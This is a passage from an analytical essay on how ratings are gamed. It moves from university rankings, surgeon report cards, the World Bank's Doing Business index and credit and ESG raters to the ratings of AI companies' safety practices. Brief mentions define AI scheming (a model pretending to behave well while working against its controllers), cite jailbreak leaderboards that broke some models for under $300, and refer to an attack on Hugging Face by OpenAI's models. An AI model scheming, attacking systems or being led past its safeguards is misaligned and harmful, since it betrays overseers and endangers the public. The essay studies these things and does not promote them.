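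Outsiders can catch this kind of gaming. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia University, compared the university's figures with its own public records and published the discrepancies. Students then sued, claiming that Columbia had reached second place in 2022 with false data, such as a report that 83% of its classes had fewer than 20 students. Stempel of Reuters reports that Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle the case, which covered about 22,000 students. Each would get about $273 if all of them applied, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025). The settlement was a small penalty for several years of inflated rankings, and it came three years after the last of them.

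### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In December 1990, New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can learn things that no database includes. Surgeons could therefore improve their scores by turning away patients who were sicker than their records showed.

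Suppose a hospital has 100 surgical patients, 20 of whom are at high risk in ways the rater cannot see. Each of these 20 has a 10% chance of dying with surgery and a 20% chance without it. Each of the other 80 has a 2% chance of dying in surgery. If the hospital operates on everyone, it can expect 3.6 deaths and a published death rate of 3.6%. If it refuses the 20, its published rate falls to 2%, but it can expect 5.6 deaths among the same 100 people.

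Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, looked for this in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They needed a group of heart patients that hospitals could not choose, so they used people who had just had a heart attack, because the first hospital these patients reach nearly always admits them. They used difference-in-differences to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states, and judged how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had received in the previous year.

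In the two states with report cards, bypass patients' previous hospital use fell by about 4 to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients' previous hospital use did not fall in this way, so the population had not become healthier. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, and all the extra operations went to less ill patients.

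The sicker heart attack patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point. Deaths among them rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the other found no reliable increase. Healthier patients did slightly better, and costs rose for both groups.

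Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion. Hannan and colleagues in 1994 and Peterson and colleagues in 1998 found that deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell sharply once the state published its reports. Dranove and colleagues reproduced this result when they looked only at people who had the operation, finding that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute the drop to surgeons' choice of patients, since a study of only those who had surgery leaves out what happened to the people surgeons refused.

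The report cards still have some value. Other researchers found that badly rated hospitals changed how they worked and that highly rated ones gained patients. Dranove and colleagues found that teaching hospitals took on a larger share of the sickest patients, and NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes that such patients may belong there. Dranove and colleagues' data also cover at most four years of report cards, which is too short for weak surgeons to give up the operation or for others to improve much. When they used only three nearby states for comparison, the rise in costs was no longer reliable, but the harm to sicker patients remained.

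Publishing results seems to drive both gaming and improvement. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) notes that two studies found both effects when surgeons' report cards were public, and concludes that private report cards give surgeons much less reason to game their scores or improve.

In a survey published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Dranove and colleagues suggest rating hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, instead of everyone who has an operation, because a hospital can refuse to operate more easily than it can turn away someone having a heart attack. California and Wisconsin had published reports of roughly this kind. Dranove and colleagues found no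 robust sign that hospitals there were avoiding sick patients, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since those reports used cruder data and may have had little influence.

### Pressure inside the World Bank

The Doing Business index, which pushed governments around the world to change their business rules, was open to influence because the World Bank's own managers could change the scores. Some of those managers needed the goodwill of the countries being scored.

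In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and it needed China's support. Chinese officials had complained for months that 78th place in the Bank's Doing Business ranking did not reflect their reforms. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened next. The report, by lawyers at WilmerHale, drew on 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews.

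The draft ranking put China 85th. China's score had improved, but similar countries' scores had improved more. On 16 October a manager approved the report for printing. The next day aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the index team to see what would happen if China's data included Hong Kong's. The change would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over the matter on 18 October and rejected including Hong Kong's data for political reasons.

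The team next considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of an average, but this would have raised other countries too. So managers looked for items that applied to China alone and on which experts could plausibly disagree. They changed three, on starting a business, lenders' legal rights and paying taxes. This raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was advising Georgieva, replied by email: "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication."

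Two years later Djankov was running the department responsible for the index. Jordan was about to top the list of most improved countries, and Djankov wanted it moved from first place. An employee went to Jordan and found that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. On Djankov's orders, the team also left out three reforms by Azerbaijan, so Azerbaijan lost a place on the list.

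Staff knew that some of these changes were wrong. They told the investigators that they could not refuse an order from the top of the Bank without risking their jobs, and some on short contracts feared losing the right to live in the United States. The Bank also had few written rules for the index, so an employee who objected could not cite a rule that a manager was breaking.

The accused dispute much of this. Georgieva, by 2021 the head of the International Monetary Fund, wrote that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role (IMF, 2021). The IMF's board then expressed full confidence in her, saying that its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). Kim said that aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for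 a wish to improve it, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered any improper change. Djankov denied working on the 2018 report, though emails and building records contradict him. He defended the Azerbaijan decision, saying that the country's government had influenced the businesses supplying the data.

These replies concern who gave the orders. The Bank's own review had already established that staff altered the data. Machen and colleagues also stress that they do not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, since countries often lobbied about their ranks. A large shareholder's unhappiness when the Bank needed its support was enough to get the data changed, without threats or bribes from outside.

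As early as 2013, an independent panel advised the Bank to drop the overall ranking, but the Bank refused, according to Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*. In early 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, publicly questioned Chile's ranking. Georgieva wrote to Chile's finance minister that this was not management's view, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Romer then backed down, writing in *My Unclear Comments about the Doing Business Report* that he had seen no sign of manipulation. After the WilmerHale investigation he wrote, in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, that he had been right to worry about how easily people could manipulate the rankings. A critic writing for Scroll.in had meanwhile shown that the ranks of both Chile and India moved much less when calculated with a consistent method, so India's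 celebrated climb was partly due to changes in the formula.

Staff reported the altered data internally in June 2020. The World Bank stopped publication that August, ordered an audit and began to check changes to the previous five reports, according to its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020). Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, independent audits, public data and a ban on showing rankings outside the team before they were final. The Bank abolished the index on 16 September 2021, the day it released their findings, so it never tried these safeguards on the index. The first edition of its replacement, Business Ready, appeared in 2024 without an overall ranking.

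### Whether the counted reforms did any good

Even with honest data, it would have been unclear whether the index measured anything useful. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group examined this in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* (2022). The index had recorded 2,960 reforms since 2010. In ten countries that the evaluators studied closely, most ranks had changed a great deal, but they found it hard to link the changes to investment, jobs or productivity.

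| Country | Rank in 2010 report | Rank in 2020 report | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 128 | 53 | Growth in output and jobs slowed |
| India | 133 | 63 | Business groups and foreign investors did not feel the benefit |
| Russia | 120 | 28 | Surveys showed some obstacles to construction getting worse |
| Rwanda | 67 | 38 | Ranked fourth in the world for credit, yet 12% of firms had bank finance for investment |

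One country had thoroughly simplified its construction permits, but businesses said the last step was still a meeting with an official who expected a bribe, which the index did not count.

Of the rigorous studies the evaluators collected, 85% linked reforms like these to some economic benefit. Cheaper registration, for instance, encouraged people to start firms. Several governments also set up agencies to improve their rank and later used those agencies for reforms that earned no points. But the evaluators could not isolate the effect of a better rank on growth or employment, because small changes in the statistical model changed the results and a suitable comparison group was hard to find.

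The score also failed to reflect some good work. The World Bank evaluation found that, of 38 country strategies with goals related to the index, 74% wholly or mostly met those goals, but indicators improved for only 45%.

### When the rated party pays or chooses

The World Bank also sold advice to governments that it ranked. After China's disappointing result, the Bank's leaders arranged advisory projects meant to improve China's score. Saudi Arabia had a series of large advisory contracts with the Bank, and Djankov predicted in a speech there that the advice would raise the country's score. Machen and colleagues thought the later change to Saudi Arabia's data was probably meant, in part, to reward an important client.

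Most of the staff the lawyers interviewed raised this conflict of interest. The lawyers did not find that any government had bought a rank, but warned that the contracts could look like a "pay-to-play scheme". The Bank had already barred the index's staff from advising on the indicators they measured, but several staff said conflicts were still unavoidable. According to the World Bank evaluation, client governments did not complain about the conflict when evaluators asked them directly. However, they had little reason to object to an adviser who knew how to raise their scores.

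Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, get most of their income from the organisations they rate. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have usually paid for their own ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors for company bond ratings until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that S&P had given lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds, and that the difference disappeared once S&P began charging issuers too. A general improvement in bonds would not explain the result, because Moody's ratings serve as the comparison.

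Mortgage securities helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, and the US government's commission on the crisis found that 83% of those given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this, since investors who had not paid for a rating made the same mistake. But a bank could also show a planned deal to several agencies and hire the most generous, so an agency that asked for stricter terms risked earning nothing from the deal.

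In 2008 the three largest agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for these early reviews whether or not they were hired. American regulators later required issuers to share their data with agencies they had not hired so that those agencies could publish their own ratings, but few have done so. Issuers still paid for their ratings under both remedies. Congress asked regulators to study having a public body assign the agency, but they did not adopt such a system.

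A company rated by several agencies can publicise its most favourable rating without paying any of them for it. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement, while credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation above 0.9.

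Berg and colleagues traced 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same thing in different ways. One agency might judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue. A further 38% came from covering different topics, and only 6% from weighting them differently. Readers therefore cannot remove most of the disagreement by choosing their own weights.

When rating agencies disagree, a company can publicise its most favourable rating. If six agencies agreed perfectly, 25% of companies could truthfully say that at least one agency had placed them in the top quarter. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of agencies has a correlation of 0.54, about 58% could. Colleges do something similar with a single publisher's rankings. *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes* (Moody, 2026) describes many press releases that presented results in the latest U.S.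 News rankings as good news, even when the college had fallen.

Anyone who compared two agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings could see that they disagreed. The disagreement has a benefit, because a company cannot please six raters by gaming one formula. Since July 2026 the European Union has required ESG rating agencies to be authorised, disclose their methods and keep rating separate from consulting. The rules do not make the agencies measure the same things, so companies will still be able to pick the most flattering result.

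### A checklist for gaming and capture

A rise in score is weaker evidence of better conduct when these conditions hold.

| Condition | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The rated organisation supplies the data and nobody verifies them | Compare a few figures with public records, as Thaddeus did |
| It can choose which cases count | Look at the people or products it left out |
| It knows much more than the rater about how hard each case is | Ask staff whether they now avoid hard cases |
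| A tiny change in score moves it many places | See how close its neighbours' scores are |
| The rater needs its money, data or goodwill | Read the rater's accounts and list its other contracts |
| Interested people see results while they can still change | Ask who receives drafts and whether the rater records later edits |
| The rater can change its method without notice | Recalculate old scores with the new method |
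| The rater's staff cannot safely object | Ask how secure their jobs are and where they can complain |
| Several raters disagree, and the organisation picks which to quote | Look up all of its ratings, including those it doesn't mention |
| Nobody measures the real outcome independently | Find out what evidence could show that a high score was wrong |

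## How AI companies are rated on safety

Most AI safety raters score a company on what it has published about its tests, policies and management, and sometimes on its answers to their questions. Some newer schemes test the company's models instead. Raters define safety differently, so the same company can do well in one rating and badly in another.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition mainly by how capable their models were on a public leaderboard in April, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find dangerous flaws in its models. They used company documents, news reports, other researchers' test results and a 35-question survey. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not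 reflect the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models the following month.

The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): how the company tests for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the tests
- Current harms (9): benchmark results, privacy, military use and how the company has handled real incidents
- Safety frameworks (4): what its published policy says about finding, measuring and reducing risks
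- Existential safety (4): its plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- Governance and accountability (4): its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information sharing (10): its disclosures, voluntary pledges and lobbying, and whether it answered the institute's own survey

Seven reviewers, mostly academics, then grade the companies. Each covers the domains that match their expertise, reads the evidence on every indicator and gives each company one grade per domain, from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0). Reviewers work from written grading standards but have no formula for combining the indicators, so each decides which indicators matter most. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

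| Company | Score | Grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
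| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta, for example, came fourth. For governance, the reviewers read about its legal structure, how openly it publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is and how it has treated staff who speak out. They thought the policy was reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The individual grades are confidential, but suppose one reviewer cared most about the policy and gave a C (2.0), while another cared most about the agreement and gave a D- (0.7). The average would be 1.35, a D+, which is the grade Meta got.

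Meta also got a D+ for information sharing and for risk assessment, where it ran more tests than before but none for manipulation. It got a C- for safety frameworks because it carefully described how disasters could happen but did not disclose its danger thresholds. In current harms, a $375 million jury finding over children's safety counted against it. It failed existential safety, as did every company outside the top three.

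A D+ covers scores from 1.3 up to 1.7, so we can work out from Meta's six letter grades only that its average lies between 1.05 and 1.47. The institute averaged the underlying numbers and got 1.32. Differences of a few hundredths are too small to take seriously. OpenAI's 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary for a C+, appears as a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text.

No company scored above a C+, but that result depends on existential safety counting for a sixth of the total. Without that domain, Anthropic would average about 2.9, a B-. Weighting all the domains equally makes sense for an institute worried about people losing control of AI, but a hospital choosing a chatbot might reasonably care more about the grades for current harms.

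The institute acknowledges several weaknesses in its evidence. Its staff cannot verify what companies tell them, so they assume that official reports are true. When a company discloses little, they often cannot tell whether it also does little. They could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because companies rarely publish the figure. They call benchmark results a minimum standard, since benchmarks miss harms such as suicides linked to chatbots. They also say the index may undervalue a company's safety culture.

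The reviewers' discretion also causes problems. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to judge on governance, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. Both views are defensible, but they lead to different grades for the same lack of information. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed overall.

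### Counting disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 34 indicators about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use.

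The researchers contacted 23 companies, of which seven wrote reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for six others with the help of an AI agent. On average, the agent found information they had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the information or disclose more, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the index.

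The companies' average score was 41. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators after the previous edition, so a fall in a company's score may partly reflect harder indicators.

IBM's score of 95 is nearly seven times xAI's, but the scores measure disclosure rather than safety. A company gets a point for publishing an evaluation of its model's risks even if the results are alarming. On some indicators, it can also earn a point by explaining that another firm, such as its cloud provider, holds the information. Many of the disclosures, such as how much water it took to train the model, have little to do with catastrophic accidents. Others matter a great deal for judging safety, such as whether outsiders tested the model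 before release and how the company protects its weights from theft.

### Scoring promises

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, looked only at what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept, for example as a number of deaths. Scores run from 0% for no mention, through 25% for a partial answer and 50% for a moderate one, up to 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than one that it "may consider" it.

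The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked the results. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

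The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best answer that any of the twelve companies had given on each criterion. So the typical company could triple its score without inventing anything, but it would still be only a little over halfway to the standard.

That standard comes largely from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their practices. AI companies fall further short of it in some areas than in others. A company that copied its rivals' best governance practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so most companies are leaving out things that a rival already does. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% for its description of an executive responsible for risk, a criterion on which the median was zero. A company that copied the best risk analysis would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on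 stating how much risk it would accept, so companies have no good example to copy there.

Stelling and colleagues give their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can see which sentences lost it marks. But they score what companies promise, not whether companies keep those promises. xAI's framework promised to share the results of safety evaluations, yet the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A framework can also get credit for a danger threshold that is too high to be useful. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025 that it has since replaced.

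*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on whether the material they had published by the end of 2024 showed that they had kept the eight pledges they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. It breaks the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

Companies averaged 92% on the pledge to label AI-generated sound and pictures, largely because many of them did not make models that produce either and got the points automatically. They averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven companies scored zero. Secrecy may partly explain these low scores, since a company might not want thieves to know how it guards its weights.

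The pledges were also vague. The paper's two scorers agreed on only 75.6% of their decisions, when two people tossing coins would agree on half. They had to decide, for instance, what counted as "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, although, according to the paper, encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The AI Safety Index's reviewers looked at Meta's record on children instead of its partnerships, and cited that record as a reason for a poor grade.

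### One person's scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher worried that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, created AI Lab Watch (2025) on his own to record what companies were doing to prevent one. It used public information to score seven companies in seven weighted categories. Risk assessment had the largest weight, at 27%, followed by preparing for scheming, at 21%. Scheming is when an AI system pretends to behave well while working against the people controlling it.

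In July 2025 Anthropic led with 27%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. Meta got 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Scores were low because the questions were about preparing for far more dangerous systems than companies then had. For example, no company scored above 5% on security, where doing well required preparing to defend model weights against the world's best-equipped intelligence agencies.

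The website described its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls", and Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitted to not feeling great about the numbers. Readers asked why, given those doubts, there were so many of them, and what a score of 100% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing. This is probably true of large gaps, such as 27% against 5%, but much less so of small ones, such as 21% against 17%.

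The site's ratings also depended on one person, Stein-Perlman, who announced in September 2025 that the site was no longer being kept up to date. Its scores are now well over a year old, and the companies have since replaced their models and several of their policies. The AI Safety Index still uses the site's list of companies' safety research, with newer papers added.

### Testing the models

A company cannot raise its score on a direct test of its model by writing a better policy. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that measures how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken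 for less than $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. SaferAI applied the same idea when it calculated what companies could achieve by copying each other.

Other trackers test more ordinary behaviour. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It measures both because a model could avoid helping criminals by refusing everything, but it would then be useless to everyone else. The index combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse when faced with common tricks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another new scheme, which found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with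 open-weight models doing worst.

These tests come closer to what customers and the public encounter, but they cannot detect whether a company guards its model weights well, lets staff raise concerns, or uses a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

### What each rating can detect

Most of the ratings concentrate on one or two of the four levels of response: disclosure, written policy, practice and costly decisions.

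| Rating | Evidence | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Companies' reports and public documents | Disclosure |
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks alone | Written policy |
| Scoring of the White House pledges | Companies' own public statements | Practice, as far as companies describe it |
| AI Lab Watch | Public information on tests, research and plans | Practice, and preparation for later risks |
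| AI Safety Index | Public documents, a survey, incidents and benchmarks | Disclosure, policy and practice together |
| Trackers that test models | Models' responses | One part of practice |

A company's overall grade on the AI Safety Index could change because of a new document, a lawsuit or a better benchmark result. To learn which, a reader has to look at the grades for each domain, and sometimes at the reviewers' comments.

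No rating systematically measures costly safety decisions. None of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators is devoted to whether a company has delayed or withheld a model. Costly decisions can still affect a grade indirectly. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in early 2026 after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The index's reviewers credited Anthropic for its limits on surveillance but criticised its other military work, and both judgements went into a single domain grade that also covered benchmarks, privacy and watermarking. A company that gave up a year's revenue for safety might gain no more from these ratings than one that published several good documents.

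### Why the ratings disagree

The ratings agree most about the top and bottom companies, usually placing Anthropic and OpenAI near the top and xAI and DeepSeek near the bottom. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's framework indicators and some of its evidence, as well as AI Lab Watch's research list. The positions of companies in the middle can depend heavily on who is rating them.

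| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks, 2025 | White House pledges, to end of 2024 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% | 17% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 77% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% | 5% |
| Microsoft | Not rated | 18% | 73% | 3% |
| Amazon | Not rated | 18% | 67% | Not rated |
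| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Not rated | 3% |
| Nvidia | Not rated | 16% | 50% | Not rated |
| Cohere | Not rated | 8% | 43% | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not rated | Not rated | 1% |

SaferAI also scored G42, from the United Arab Emirates, at 24%, which put it third. Magic scored 11% and Naver 10%.

The clearest disagreement between raters is over Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead, by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, in the version that Stelling and colleagues cite. Multiplying the difference between the two companies' July 2025 scores in each category by the category's weight gives the number of points it contributed to that gap.

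| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |

Testing and published research account for about 70% of the gap, and SaferAI ignored both. It had counted such work in an earlier edition but stopped, partly because large companies publish more than small ones. Its researchers read only the frameworks and preferred Meta's because it set out specific disaster scenarios and made firmer commitments to monitor models after release, while DeepMind's used more phrases like "if deemed necessary". Both ratings could be right, since Meta may have written a slightly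 better policy while doing much less safety work.

The weights matter surprisingly little here. If AI Lab Watch had weighted its seven categories equally, DeepMind would have scored 20% and Meta 4%. Weights matter more when companies' scores are close. Meta's one-point lead in SaferAI's assessment comes from better scores in three of the four groups, but DeepMind scored higher on treating risks, 27% to 20%. Doubling that group's weight would put DeepMind ahead, by about 22% to 21%, so neither order deserves much confidence.

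The effect of the raters' judgement is harder to isolate because they rarely look at the same evidence. The closest comparison is the frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index, where the reviewers used SaferAI's indicators but chose their own grades. SaferAI had rated Meta slightly above DeepMind, while the reviewers gave DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so the reversal may reflect those updates rather than a difference in judgement.

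A company's score can depend heavily on the standard used. On protecting model weights, the White House study gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft 67% each because they had described some of their precautions. AI Lab Watch gave them 0%, 3% and 0% respectively for security because it scored them on whether they were preparing for attacks by the most capable states. Readers therefore shouldn't compare percentages from different schemes as if they measured the same thing, and an average of all the ratings would be close to meaningless.

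Model tests can reveal differences between companies with similar safety grades. The AI Safety Index gave Google DeepMind the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI for risk assessment, and the same C as OpenAI for current harms. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found that Google's model would help with an attack for less than $300, while the other two companies' models resisted. The index's reviewers had assessed whether DeepMind looks for dangers, while FAR.AI tested how well one of its products resists them. A buyer worried about misuse should probably give more weight to FAR.AI's result, though it covers only one model at one time and Google could fix the weakness in the next version.

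## What AI companies did after they were rated

Two of these ratings have run long enough to compare companies before and after they saw their scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the AI Safety Index has appeared four times since late 2024.

### Three years of transparency scores

The average score on the transparency index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. A few companies followed roughly this pattern, disclosing more after they were first rated and less a year later, but the averages exaggerate the rise and fall because the researchers changed both their method and the list of companies.

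For the first edition, the researchers themselves searched for public information on ten companies. For the second, they asked 19 companies to write reports covering every indicator, and 14 did. The reports could include facts that a company had never published. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and that every company scored in both years disclosed something new. For AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha, about half of their points came from this new information.

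The reports that companies wrote for the raters are the strongest evidence that a rating has changed what AI companies do, because they contained information that had not appeared before. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their models, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. Other disclosures took almost no effort, such as a statement that the company had used no human labour to create its training data. The average score of 58 covers only companies that agreed to write a report, since those that refused got no score that year.

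The average then fell by 17 points in 2025. Nine companies have scores for both years, and their average fell by only about six.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not rated | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Not rated | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | Slightly above 66 | 66 | Small fall |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
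| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The other 11 points come from changes in which companies were rated. Those that dropped out after 2024 had scored higher than those that stayed, which accounts for about three points. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged a score of about 22, which accounts for about eight points.

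Even the six points overstate the change in behaviour, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others harder to meet. A company could once earn a point by roughly describing what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it trained the model to have. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, so the researchers had to rely mostly on what they could find themselves. Among the seven companies that wrote reports in both years, the average fell by only a point or two, because gains at IBM and Writer nearly offset the losses elsewhere.

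Some companies withdrew information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used. Meta published a technical report describing the behaviour it prohibited in Llama 2, but published no such report for Llama 4. Stricter indicators cannot explain these cases, because each company withheld a fact about a later model that it had published about an earlier one.

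Google said that figures on computing, combined with other details, could help rivals or attackers work out its methods. Anthropic gave a standard answer about protecting its competitive position for 27 of the 100 indicators. IBM published nearly everything, but this is weak evidence that such secrecy is unnecessary, because IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build and a company that has spent far more has more to protect.

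Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked fourth to eighth out of 13 companies in 2025. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little reason to compete for the top.

The earlier scores partly support this. Amazon scored 12 in 2023, still the lowest score in the index's history, then rose to 41 the next year and stayed close to that. AI21 Labs also began near the bottom and improved greatly. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second among the six companies scored every year to last and second-last. Mean reversion would not normally reverse the order of leaders and laggards, though it could bring them closer together. Meta and OpenAI seem not to have strongly wanted to keep their lead.

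The five companies may also score similarly because they have similar secrets, lawyers and regulators. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the forum coordinates the companies' disclosures.

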